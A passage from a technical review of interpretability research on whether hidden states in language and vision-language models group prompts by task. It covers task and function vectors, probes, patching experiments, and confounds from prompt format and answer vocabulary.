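The researchers then looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation. Each prompt had 20 examples in the form "word: answer" and ended with a new query. They took the hidden state at the colon after the query, the second-to-last token.

At each layer, some of the variance in new prompts lay in the subspace spanned by the 12 task vectors. This share rose through the early layers, peaked between 41% and 71% of the way through the model, and fell towards the output. It peaked at 59% in layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and at 55% in layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Across all 12 models, the peak share ranged from 51% to 70%.

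At the best layer, the researchers expressed each hidden state as a weighted combination of five task vectors and checked whether the largest weight belonged to the correct task. After one example, it did 18% to 32% of the time, which is about chance. After four examples, it did at least 97% of the time in every model, and at the final query it always did. As in the small models, the states started between the task vectors and moved to the correct one as examples accumulated.

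A probe may identify the task just as well in the last layers even if task accounts for a smaller share of the variance there. For example, the share falls if the states spread out by answer while the distances between tasks stay the same. The five-way test used only the best layer of each model, so it doesn't show how reliably these tasks can be identified from the last layer.

The researchers also tried unusual tasks, such as giving the first letter of the query or spelling the answer backwards. States from these prompts lay mostly outside the subspace, so the 12 task vectors do not describe every task. Prompts for an unusual task could still form a cluster elsewhere.

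In Gemma-3-4B, about 38% of the variance for ordinary sentences with no task lay in the task subspace, compared with almost none in the other models. The researchers attribute this to a large direction that the model's hidden states share regardless of the input. The figure for prompts with unusual tasks was 41%, so a raw value of that size is not evidence of a task in this model. Gemma-3-4B was also the only multimodal model in the group, although the researchers tested it only with text.

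### Personas at the last layer

Another experiment did use the final hidden state of pretrained models. Here the "task" is to answer as a particular persona, such as a psychopath or someone interested in science. The prompt contains up to 128 exchanges, each with a question about whether the model would say a certain statement, followed by the persona's yes or no answer. It ends with a new statement and no answer. The researchers compared the states for the same statement across five personas, which removes the effect of the statement itself.

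One study expressed the last-layer state at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a combination of five persona vectors. With no previous exchanges, every persona had a weight of 0.20. With 128 exchanges, the right persona's weight rose to between 0.67 and 0.72, while the others fell to 0.07 or 0.08. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the right persona's weight reached 0.59. The weights also correlated with how strongly each model favoured the answer that fitted the persona, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.97.

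The final hidden state still contained information about the persona, but the states did not form one cluster per persona. At layer 12 of the Llama model, the states for 12 statements under the psychopathy persona converged on the same point. At layer 32, the last, they split into two groups. The states for statements that the persona would deny moved away from the rest, toward the coming answer.

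This is the clearest example of re-encoding in a pretrained model. The split follows from the readout argument, since "yes" and "no" require different final states whatever the persona. However, this task has only two possible answers. The final states for a task with hundreds of answers, such as naming capitals, could form many more groups.

### Grid puzzles and types of action

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) measured grouping in larger and more recent models, up to and including the last layer. They used puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The models received the grids as text, with each row in brackets.

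A program generated 1,600 puzzles by combining a layout of objects, a selector that picks some of them, and an action such as recolouring, removing or moving. Each puzzle also belongs to one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Two puzzles can share an action but little else. For example, one might recolour lines inside a box while another recolours the topmost object.

For each puzzle, Mondorf and colleagues gave the model three examples and took the hidden state at the bracket that closes the last output grid. They repeated this with eight sets of examples, averaged the eight states, and subtracted the mean over all puzzles. They then checked whether a reference puzzle was closer, by cosine distance, to a puzzle with the same label or to one with a different label. The separation score is the share of comparisons in which the same-label puzzle was closer, with ties counted as half.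 Chance is 50%.

Suppose two puzzles with the same action as the reference are at distances of 0.2 and 0.5 from it, and two with other actions are at 0.3 and 0.6. Comparing each same-action puzzle with each of the others gives four comparisons. The same-action puzzle is closer to the reference in three of them, so the separation is 75%. Fully separated clusters would score 100%.

In Qwen3.5-27B, the states in early layers grouped mainly by layout. Separation by action rose from 61.6% to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39, where separation was 64.5% by concept, 62.5% by layout and 57.7% by selector. At the final layer, separation by action was 70.5%, still the highest of the four. In two other models, separation by action also fell only a little between its peak and the final layer.

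| Model | Action separation, layer 0 | Peak | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.6% | 73.4% (layer 39) | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.5% | 69.7% (layer 30) | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.9% | 67.9% (layer 20) | 65.2% |

A score of 70.5% shows a clear tendency to cluster, but the clusters are far from separate, since almost three in ten comparisons come out wrong. If both sets of distances were normally distributed with the same spread, their means would differ by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small vision model on the puzzles, with a learned vector for each puzzle, and those vectors scored 86.2%.

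The score also measures clustering by type of action, not by individual task. The average states of different puzzles tend to be closer if the puzzles share an action. The experiment cannot show whether prompts for the same puzzle lie close together, because averaging over eight sets of examples removes most of the variation between them.

The state in this experiment also comes before the test grid in the prompt, so the model does not predict its answer from it. After the closing bracket, the model mainly has to predict whether another row follows or the grid ends. Knowing the action helps little with that prediction, yet the last layer still reflects the action. But subtracting the mean and comparing angles can reveal differences that are very small relative to the whole state, so the score does not measure how large the differences between actions are.

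Puzzles with the same action may also look alike. To control for this, Mondorf and colleagues compared only pairs of puzzles with the same layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. At the layer where Qwen3.5-27B's separation by action peaked, the strictest version of this control lowered it only slightly, from 73.4% to 71.6%. In the late layers, the control lowered the separation substantially. Similar appearance therefore accounts for more of the grouping at the last layer than in the middle of the network.

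The result for the last layer also depends on the kind of puzzle. In Qwen3.5-27B, separation by action at the final layer was 74.2% for the eight concepts about which objects to select, such as "inside and outside", and 61.1% for the eight about what to do with the objects, such as "copy" and "count". For the second group, the scores for layout, selector and concept were also around 60%. In Gemma-4-31B, layout again had the highest final-layer score of the four for this second group.

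## Do vision-language decoders group prompts by task?

In the middle layers of at least one vision-language model, hidden states at the final position group mostly by task, whether the prompt specifies the task with text or pictures. Studies of the last layer have mostly tested other things, such as whether a probe can detect an unanswerable question or a failing robot. Their results suggest that the final hidden state depends heavily on the upcoming answer, although it also contains information about the type of request.

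### How an image reaches the final position

LLaVA-1.5 divides a square crop of the image into 576 patches (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*). The CLIP image encoder computes a vector for each patch, and a small adapter network converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses. The resulting visual tokens come before the question's tokens.

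Visual tokens do not correspond to words when they enter the decoder, but some do in later layers. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to images with one large object. In the best layer for each image, 23.7% of the tokens covering the object decoded to its name.

They also tested when information about an object reaches the final position. They asked LLaVA-1.5 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and blocked the final position from attending to the object's visual tokens and their immediate neighbours. Doing this in the first ten layers had no effect, but doing it in layers 15 to 24 cut performance to 82% of its original level, and doing it in every layer cut it to 67%. The final position therefore gets some of its information directly from the object's tokens, mainly from the middle layers onwards. The rest must come through other tokens or from guesses based on the context.

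### Six tasks in text and pictures

Luo and colleagues tested whether different ways of specifying a task lead to the same task vector. They used six tasks: naming a country's capital, a country's currency, an animal's Latin name, the word for an animal's young, a food's colour, and a food's flavour. Each prompt contained five examples, either all text or all pictures, with flags representing countries in the pictures.

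Their main experiment extended text-only patching to pictures. They took the hidden state at the delimiter before an answer in a prompt with text examples, and patched it into a prompt that contained only a picture. If the model then responded to a picture of a flag with the country's capital, the hidden state must have specified the task in a form that also worked for images. They used 30 validation items per task to choose the layer, tested on 100 others, and counted an answer as correct if its first token matched that of the expected answer.

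The table shows results for Idefics2, an eight-billion-parameter model designed to learn from image examples. All queries are images. The first column of numbers gives the accuracy of always repeating the most common answer among the examples.

| Task | Most common answer | Text examples in prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0% | 11% | 61% | 71% |
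| Currency | 12% | 3% | 40% | 57% |
| Latin name | 0% | 41% | 48% | 43% |
| Young animal | 18% | 13% | 62% | 12% |
| Food colour | 24% | 21% | 53% | 41% |
| Food flavour | 31% | 18% | 39% | 35% |
| Average | 14% | 18% | 51% | 43% |

Using the vector from text examples worked much better than putting the same examples in the prompt, which often led the model to describe the picture or repeat the input instead of doing the task. So a prompt can fully specify a task and still not put the final position in a state that produces the right answer.

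Patching also helped the other two models, but less. Average accuracy rose from 18% to 32% in LLaVA-v1.5 and from 9% to 31% in Mantis-Fuyu. On some tasks, patching did no better than always giving the most common answer. LLaVA-v1.5, for example, matched that baseline when naming young animals (18%) and food flavours (31%).

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on questions from an existing data set, such as what colour a man's shirt is. Here the text examples were detailed descriptions of images. Idefics2 could use them in the prompt, reaching 63% accuracy, compared with 69% with the patched vector. The large advantage of patching in the main experiment may therefore depend on the kind of example.

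### Are the vectors the same for text and images?

Luo and colleagues describe the task representation as invariant to modality, meaning that text and images lead to the same one. Their results for all four combinations of source and query suggest that the vectors are similar enough to be interchangeable, but not equally good. These are the averages for Idefics2:

| Source of the vector | Text queries | Image queries |
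|---|---|---|
| Text examples | 65% | 51% |
| Image examples | 42% | 31% |

Vectors from text examples worked better than vectors from image examples on both kinds of query, so the two are not identical. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples are harder because the model must first recognise what each picture shows. The results for young animals fit this explanation. Vectors from images gave the right answer only 3% to 4% of the time, and the model did poorly even with the image examples in its prompt. For capitals, where the model could use the image examples, the vector from them gave the right answer for 81% of text queries.

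Instructions can also produce task vectors. When Luo and colleagues ignored capitalisation, a vector from an instruction worked about as well as one from five text examples. Averaging the two vectors improved accuracy by 18% over the examples alone. The instruction contains no sample answers, so its vector's effect cannot depend on them. But two vectors can have similar effects without being close together, and research on text-only models has found function vectors that differ between prompt formats.

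An instruction vector can sometimes override a question already in the prompt. Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 an image with one question and patched in the vector for another question about the same image. The model attempted the second question 36% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 9% when that question was in the system prompt instead and 10% when the model was given only the first question.

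### What training on images preserves

Developers often build a vision-language model by training an existing language model further on images. Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to both versions and compared the task vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between LLaVA-v1.5 and its base model, Vicuna, and 0.89 between Idefics2 and its base model, Mistral. Mismatched pairs averaged 0.58.

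The baseline is high, as expected with anisotropic hidden states, but the matching pairs are clearly closer. Vectors from the base language models also worked in the vision-language models. Idefics2 answered image queries with 52% accuracy using vectors from Mistral, which had never processed an image, and 51% using its own. LLaVA-v1.5 scored 37% with its base model's vectors and 32% with its own.

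These cosines show that further training changed the task vectors little. They do not measure how close one model's task vectors from text prompts are to its task vectors from image prompts, because both versions received text.

### From the colon to the answer

Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last delimiter in every layer of Idefics2, using 100 sets of examples for each task. They describe an input phase in roughly the first 50% of the layers, a task phase in the next 40% and an answer phase in the last 10%. For the capital task, the hidden state first decodes to "auf", which in this model corresponds to the colon at that position, then to words related to the task, such as "headquarters", and finally to an answer such as "Rome". Text and image examples produced the same sequence.

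Idefics2 has 32 layers, so the answer phase covers only about the last three and includes the final hidden state. This agrees with the readout argument and with the results from the small transformers in which task information merged into the prediction near the output.

The boundaries between the phases are less certain than these percentages suggest. To plot them, Luo and colleagues compared the probabilities of only three tokens: "auf", a word for the task such as "capital", and the right answer. One of these can be much more probable than the other two even if many other tokens in the full vocabulary are more probable still. Earlier information may also remain after a different token becomes the most probable of the three. For example, the last three layers could still encode the task in a form that does not decode to "capital".

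Only some of the decoded words describe the task. At layer 18, in the task phase, the currency vectors decoded to "currency" and the Latin-name vectors to "species" and "genus". But the colour vectors from text examples decoded to "yellow", "pink" and "green", which are possible answers. The flavour vectors decoded to "flavor" and "taste" for text examples, and to "yes", "none" and "anger" for image examples.

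Patching worked best near the middle of LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2, and somewhat later in Mantis-Fuyu. For most tasks, accuracy peaked sharply at one depth, but for food colour and flavour it stayed high in later layers. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because these tasks have few possible answers. A patch near the output mostly transfers the source prompt's own answer, and "sweet" is often right for another food, while "Athens" is almost never right for another country.

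### The clusters at layer 23

Luo and colleagues made their t-SNE plot from the hidden states of Idefics2 at layer 23, which is also in the task phase. The plot has 30 points for each combination of task and modality, or 360 in all, and each point comes from a different set of examples. They applied the model's final normalisation to the states before running t-SNE.

The points for the final position, where the model combines the examples, group largely by task, with text and image prompts mixed together. The exceptions are food colour and food flavour, which overlap. Luo and colleagues attribute the overlap to the correlation between a food's colour and its flavour. At the same layer, the vectors for the example images and words separate by modality and show no grouping by task.

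A shared subject cannot fully explain the grouping, because the capital and currency tasks both use countries yet form separate groups. Shared answer words are harder to rule out, because image examples still have written answers. In both modalities, prompts for the capital task contain city names and prompts for the currency task contain currency names. Prompts that give only an instruction would have avoided this problem, but the plot includes none.

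Luo and colleagues used patching for a stricter test of alignment, so their evidence for the grouping itself is mainly visual. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) did measure clustering in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, but in an image-only model that fills in the missing quarter of a grid of pictures. The tasks include colouring a grey image and separating an object from its background. They scored each activation by dividing its variance across all tasks by its average variance within a task, so an activation that changes mainly with the task scores highly.

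The attention head with the highest variance score had a silhouette score of 0.36 for grouping by task, while the three lowest-ranked heads had silhouette scores slightly below zero. Hojel and colleagues caution that a high variance score can also reflect other differences between tasks, such as the range of colours in the pictures. This model has no equivalent of a language model's final position, and its useful task vectors were spread over many positions in both the encoder and the decoder.

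### Late states and the range of possible answers

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (De Senneville, Bou et al., 2026) uses the final hidden state of vision-language models directly. It notes, citing earlier work, that inputs leading to the same next token have almost identical last-layer states. It therefore uses the penultimate layer's state when a question has many possible answers, which improves its results.

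Their method approximates the model's response to a fixed question as a linear function of the image:

h ≈ b + J(v − v₀)

Here v is the average of the visual tokens that cover an object, and v₀ is the mean of v over a sample of images. The vector b is the average state that the question produces over the same sample, and the matrix J describes how the state changes with the object. Both b and J depend on the question. For example, changing a yellow taxi to a blue one should move the state further if the question is about colour than if it is about material.

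Because b is an average over images, it keeps what the prompts for one question have in common, as the average state for a task did in the small transformers. b seems to contain the range of possible answers. When de Senneville and colleagues removed b, the approximation sometimes gave words related to the object instead of the attribute, such as "taxi" instead of "yellow". They corrected this by allowing only the 200 tokens that b made most likely.

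This is evidence that late hidden states reflect the type of question, at least through the answers it allows. But b is an average, and individual states could still be scattered widely around it. The average also depends on the sample of images. In one case, b made "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red", a bias that de Senneville and colleagues attribute to the colours in their sample. For colours absent from the sample, the linear approximation was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the full model.

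### Unanswerable and unsafe questions

In the earlier paper *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the type of request from the logits for the first token of the answer. They tested seven models, including LLaVA-v1.5, on three distinctions: answerable versus unanswerable questions, safe versus unsafe requests, and ordinary versus deceptive questions, such as asking what three cats are doing in a picture of two cats.

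A probe on these logits is also a probe on the final hidden state. The logits are W_U z, where z is the normalised state, so a probe with weights u computes

u · (W_U z) = (W_Uᵀ u) · z

A linear probe on the logits with weights u is also a linear probe on the last-layer state z, with weights W_Uᵀ u. Logits and last-layer states should therefore give similar results, and Zhao and colleagues found that this was usually true when they probed the last token of the prompt. Hidden states from middle layers gave better results than either.

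Probing the probabilities instead of the logits reduced performance significantly, but probing the logarithms of the probabilities restored it almost completely. This suggests that much of the relevant information is in the tail of the distribution. Unlikely tokens all have probabilities near zero, which a linear probe can hardly distinguish, but the logarithms of those probabilities can differ greatly.

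For LLaVA-v1.5 with seven billion parameters, the probe identified unanswerable questions with an AUC of about 0.90. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The result was nearly the same whether the prompt asked the question itself, added a hint that it might be unanswerable, or asked whether it was answerable. The label is the same as the answer the model should give only in the last case. The final hidden state thus contained information about the request beyond the correct first word.

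Much of this information could come from the wording and appearance of the prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on CLIP's vectors, without any language model. The table compares the AUCs.

| Distinction | CLIP, image only | CLIP, text only | CLIP, both | LLaVA-v1.5 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
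| Deceptive | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The text alone was enough to detect deceptive questions with an AUC of 0.92, even though these questions conflict with their pictures and detecting them should require both text and image. Unsafe requests often contained phrases like "without leaving a trace", and their images tended to be darker. The probes may therefore respond largely to such cues.

### Categories within one task

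Zhao and colleagues also tested how finely the first logits separate objects. They gave models images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and always asked for a one-word label. For LLaVA, a linear classifier trained on the logits from 16 images per category identified the category 67.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the model's own answers. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 73.7% and 55.1%.

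Every prompt in this experiment sets the same task, but the final states differ enough to separate many hundreds of categories. The prompts for this task might therefore group by object in a study of several tasks.

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) also probed for answers, but in larger models (Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B). They used four kinds of yes-or-no question about images, covering colours and shapes, the spelling of a word, the parts of a document, and values in a chart. For each kind, they trained a separate linear probe at every layer to predict the right answer.

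The last token usually gave the highest accuracy, while the average of the image tokens stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best layer was often intermediate rather than final. In every model and task, the best probe was more accurate than the model's own answers. This comparison favours the probes because Kawasaki and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe and trained most of them on 100,000 labelled examples.

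They did not train a probe to tell the four kinds of question apart. A probe could probably do this easily, but the result would be uninformative because each kind of question has its own source of images. For example, the probe could separate chart questions from spelling questions by detecting a chart. A better test would ask several kinds of question about the same images, such as the colour, material and shape of one object.

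The final hidden state can also change when the task stays the same. In *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) asked models to match a video of someone assembling furniture to one of four diagrams. They measured the cosine similarity between the final hidden state and the average last-layer state of the diagram tokens. They then added a written description to each diagram, leaving the question and the correct answer unchanged.

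The similarity fell in three of four models, by 12% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 39% in InternVL3.5-8B and 59% in Qwen3-VL-8B. It rose by 24% in Qwen3.5-VL-9B. The form of the instructions therefore affects the final state even when the task is fixed. All 100 questions came from the same task, so the measurements do not show whether this effect is larger or smaller than the difference between tasks.

### Robots that fail

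Vision-language-action models use the same kind of decoder to control robots. They take camera images and an instruction such as "close the drawer" and output movements. *SAFE* (2025) examines the last-layer states of three such models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, to detect when a robot is failing.

These vectors are related to the final hidden state but not always identical to it. OpenVLA and π0-FAST generate several tokens for each movement, so the researchers tried using the first token's state, the last token's state, both, or the average of all the tokens' states. They kept whichever worked best on tasks from the training set.

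In a t-SNE plot for π0-FAST on ten simulated tasks, last-layer states from failing attempts fell in one region regardless of task, while states from successful attempts stayed outside it. This is probably because the model usually fails in the same way, with unstable movements that take the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. Similar images and similar next movements could then produce similar states, even if the model does not represent failure itself.

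OpenVLA's failures instead appeared as many small clumps scattered across the plot, and its robot tended to freeze or shake in place when it failed. A small neural network trained on the hidden states still detected OpenVLA's failures on new tasks with an AUC of 0.73. Across the simulated tests, the same type of network averaged an AUC of 0.81 on tasks from the training set and 0.78 on new ones.

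Methods based on distance sometimes transferred much less well to new tasks. One scored each state by its Mahalanobis distance to earlier successes and failures, a measure that adjusts for how much the data vary in each direction. For a version of π0, the method's AUC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.53 on new ones. This would happen if states from new tasks lay in a different region from the old ones. But new tasks also bring new objects and scenery, which could cause the same drop, and the test held out only one task for each of two robots.

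On a real robot arm with 13 more varied tasks, successes and failures no longer separated clearly in the t-SNE plot. No method exceeded an AUC of 0.64 on new tasks.

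## Are the clusters made by tasks, or by formats and answers?

Prompts for different tasks usually also differ in wording, layout and expected answers, and any of these differences could produce clusters that look like task clusters. Some researchers have tested this by keeping the task fixed and changing the format, mostly with vectors from the middle layers. They found that function vectors depend heavily on format, while some other attention heads represent a task similarly across formats. None of these experiments examined the final hidden state.

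### Five other explanations for a task cluster

Suppose a researcher plots hidden states for three common tasks and finds three clean clusters. The table lists differences between the prompts, other than the task, that could explain the clusters.

| Possible cause | Capitals (Italy → Rome) | Past tenses (go → went) | Plurals (cat → cats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input words | Countries | Verbs | Nouns |
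| Prompt template | "The capital city of Italy is" | "The past tense of go is" | "The plural of cat is" |
| Language | Place names from many languages | English | English |
| Answer vocabulary | Cities | Past-tense verbs | Plural nouns |
| Answer length | Often several tokens | Usually one token | Usually one token |

Differences in input words, template or answer vocabulary could each produce all three clusters even if the task itself had no effect. Differences in language and answer length could at least separate the capitals from the other two clusters, and language would matter more if one of the tasks were translation. Using the same arrow format for every prompt removes the template differences but not the other four.

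Answer vocabulary is the most serious of these alternatives for the final hidden state, because different predictions require different states. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the states grouped by answer regardless of task. Answer length also matters, because the first token of a long answer is often a fragment, such as "Pret" for "Pretoria".

Studies that take each task from a separate data set can have all five problems at once. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation) in Qwen3-14B. The 250 problems of each type came from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, probes on the last token's hidden state were 100% accurate, and a UMAP plot showed three separate clusters. But a probe that only identified the benchmark would have been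 just as accurate.

Sahoo and colleagues then predicted each hidden state from its benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Probe accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format. This does not follow, because each benchmark contains only one type of reasoning. Subtracting what the benchmark predicts removes the average difference between the types, whatever caused it, so accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model did represent the type of reasoning.

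Shared words are easier to test, because a classifier can use the text of the prompt alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's query calls for, and compared them with text-only classifiers.

| Method | Ordinary queries | Queries with misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
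| Short word sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

Words alone were enough to achieve most of the accuracy on ordinary queries. The probe's advantage on the misleading queries suggests that the hidden states contained information beyond the words, although the probe's accuracy also fell by a third. Reporting only the 94% would have made the hidden states seem to add much more.

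### Seven relations in three formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) has the most thorough test of format. It used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category (apple to fruit), cause and effect (rain to wet), translation, past tense and plural. Each appeared in three formats, which were open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. The paper ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

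The open-ended prompts had five examples, and the model had to answer with a word. The multiple-choice prompts had three examples, each with four options labelled (a) to (d), and ended in an opening bracket, so the model had to supply a letter. The wrong options were answers to other questions about the same relation. Antonym prompts in the two formats use the same rule but differ in layout, final token and possible answers.

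Opiełka and colleagues computed a function vector for every prompt by adding the outputs of the attention heads with the largest causal effects. They measured these effects as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged them over all formats. They then used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, to look for heads that represent a relation the same way regardless of format.

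RSA compares two tables that each have one entry for every pair of prompts, or 550,725 entries for the 1,050 prompts. The first table contains the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for the two prompts, and the second contains 1 if the prompts share a relation and 0 if they do not. The head's score is Spearman's rank correlation between the tables, so it depends on the order of the cosines, not their size.

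In a made-up example with four prompts, head A groups the prompts by relation and head B groups them by format.

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Cosine, head A | Cosine, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Plural open, plural multiple choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
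| Antonym open, plural multiple choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Antonym multiple choice, plural open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Head A scores 0.83 and head B scores 0. Head A cannot reach 1 because the "same relation" column has only two values, while the cosines have six different ranks. With seven equally common relations, perfect grouping would score only about 0.60, so a score that looks moderate may be close to the maximum.

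A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. It differs from a function vector only in how researchers choose the heads.

### How the two kinds of vector group

In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors grouped by question type. Vectors for the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while open and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal. The concept vectors grouped by relation across all three formats. They also grouped somewhat by question type, with an average similarity of 0.55.

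The concept vectors group as they do partly because Opiełka and colleagues searched for heads whose vectors group this way. The function vectors are more informative here, because a high causal effect doesn't require any particular grouping.

Answer vocabulary alone does not explain why multiple-choice prompts formed their own cluster. Their answers were letters, but when Opiełka and colleagues used unlabelled options, so that the model had to answer with a word, the function vectors still grouped by format. Multiple choice also differs from the other formats in its layout and in letting the model copy an answer from the prompt.

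A change of language mattered less in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier study of the Llama models by the same researchers (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025). When the questions were open-ended, function vectors clustered by relation (antonym or category) across two languages. The two relations fell into a single cluster in multiple choice. The function-vector heads were most sensitive to whether the model had to take the answer from the prompt or produce a new word.

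Opiełka and colleagues infer from the near-orthogonality that function vectors contain no representation of the relation that is linearly accessible across formats. But a vector could be the sum of a large format part and a small relation part. Suppose the format part has length 3 and the relation part length 1, and that all the different parts are orthogonal. The squared length of each vector is then 10, and the cosines are:

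- same format, different relation: 9/10 = 0.90
- same relation, different format: 1/10 = 0.10
- different relation and format: 0

These values would look much like the published results, even though every antonym vector contains the same antonym part. Subtracting the average vector for each format would reveal this shared part. Function vectors can therefore be nearly orthogonal and still share a part that encodes the relation.

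Two of the study's experiments are consistent with this. Among multiple-choice prompts alone, the function-vector heads common to all three formats grouped by relation. Patching also worked across formats in some cases. Patching a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open English prompts with scrambled examples raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 percentage points. Patching in the other direction had an effect of at most 2 points.

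### Different heads for different roles

Most of the heads with the largest causal effects were not among those with the highest RSA scores, although both kinds occurred in similar layers. The table gives the number of heads that appeared in both rankings.

| Model | Shared among the top 5 | Shared among the top 20 | Shared among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
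| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The best heads for one purpose are clearly not the best for the other, but the two properties are not independent. The overlap among the top 100 is roughly three to seven times what chance would produce. Even in the top 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B, four heads are shared, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance.

The difference could have arisen because patching within one format favours heads specific to that format. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues repeated the search in Llama 3.1 70B, patching from each format into the others. In each case, the new top five heads included one to four of the original top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads.

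### The opposite of "salty"

To find out what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues gave the models prompts with three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two examples of translation from English to French. The models tended to continue translating. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet".

They then added an antonym vector to the hidden state at the final position. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability for each prompt format used to derive the vector.

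| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The French function vector therefore transferred both the antonym relation and the language. The multiple-choice vector mainly transferred the format, since an opening bracket is part of the format, not an answer. The concept vectors made "sweet" more likely in all three cases.

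This is one query, but the wider results are similar. Across 100 prompts for each relation, function vectors usually had the larger effect when they came from open English questions. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the source format.

In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as those from French prompts, so function vectors seem to contain a general signal for answering in a foreign language. With concept vectors, the language of the answer depended on the prompt. In a variant with Spanish words, an antonym concept vector taken from English prompts favoured the Spanish antonym.

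Concept vectors have almost no effect on a prompt with no examples. They can only strengthen a task that is already present, while function vectors can start one that the prompt never mentions. A hidden state could therefore contain a clear, format-independent representation of a task that would not make the model perform the task if inserted into another prompt.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept-vector heads may detect the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or the concept-vector heads may form a backup circuit that normally has little effect.

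The 2025 study also found that the concept vectors grouped by format after a single example, and by relation mainly from the second example onwards. It found no format-independent vectors for "previous" and "next". Vectors for naming the day before or after Tuesday did not match those for picking out the item before or after a marker in a sequence, and grouped by whether the prompt used a familiar list, words or letters. So the vectors for antonyms are independent of format, but those for some other tasks may not be.

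### Instructions and examples

An instruction and a set of examples can specify the same task with almost no words in common. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether both kinds of prompt lead to the same function vector. They used 50 of Todd and colleagues' simple tasks and had a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, write the instructions.

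Instructions contain no example answers to shuffle, so for baselines Davidson and colleagues replaced the instructions with random tokens, Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks, matched for length and probability. In the best models, adding the resulting instruction vectors to prompts without instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

Most of the important heads differed between the two kinds of prompt. Of the top 20 heads for each, seven were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, for both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Random choice would give fewer than one shared head, so the two mechanisms partly overlap.

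Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using the heads chosen for one kind of prompt and their average outputs on the other kind. Heads chosen for instructions, with their outputs on examples, usually worked better than heads chosen for examples with their outputs on instructions. The top 20 heads for examples had two to five times the average causal effect of the top 20 for instructions, so the model seems to spread information from instructions over more heads.

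Adding both vectors together generally worked better than adding either one. For some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so at least part of the benefit comes from making a larger change to the hidden state. The two vectors might also contain different information.

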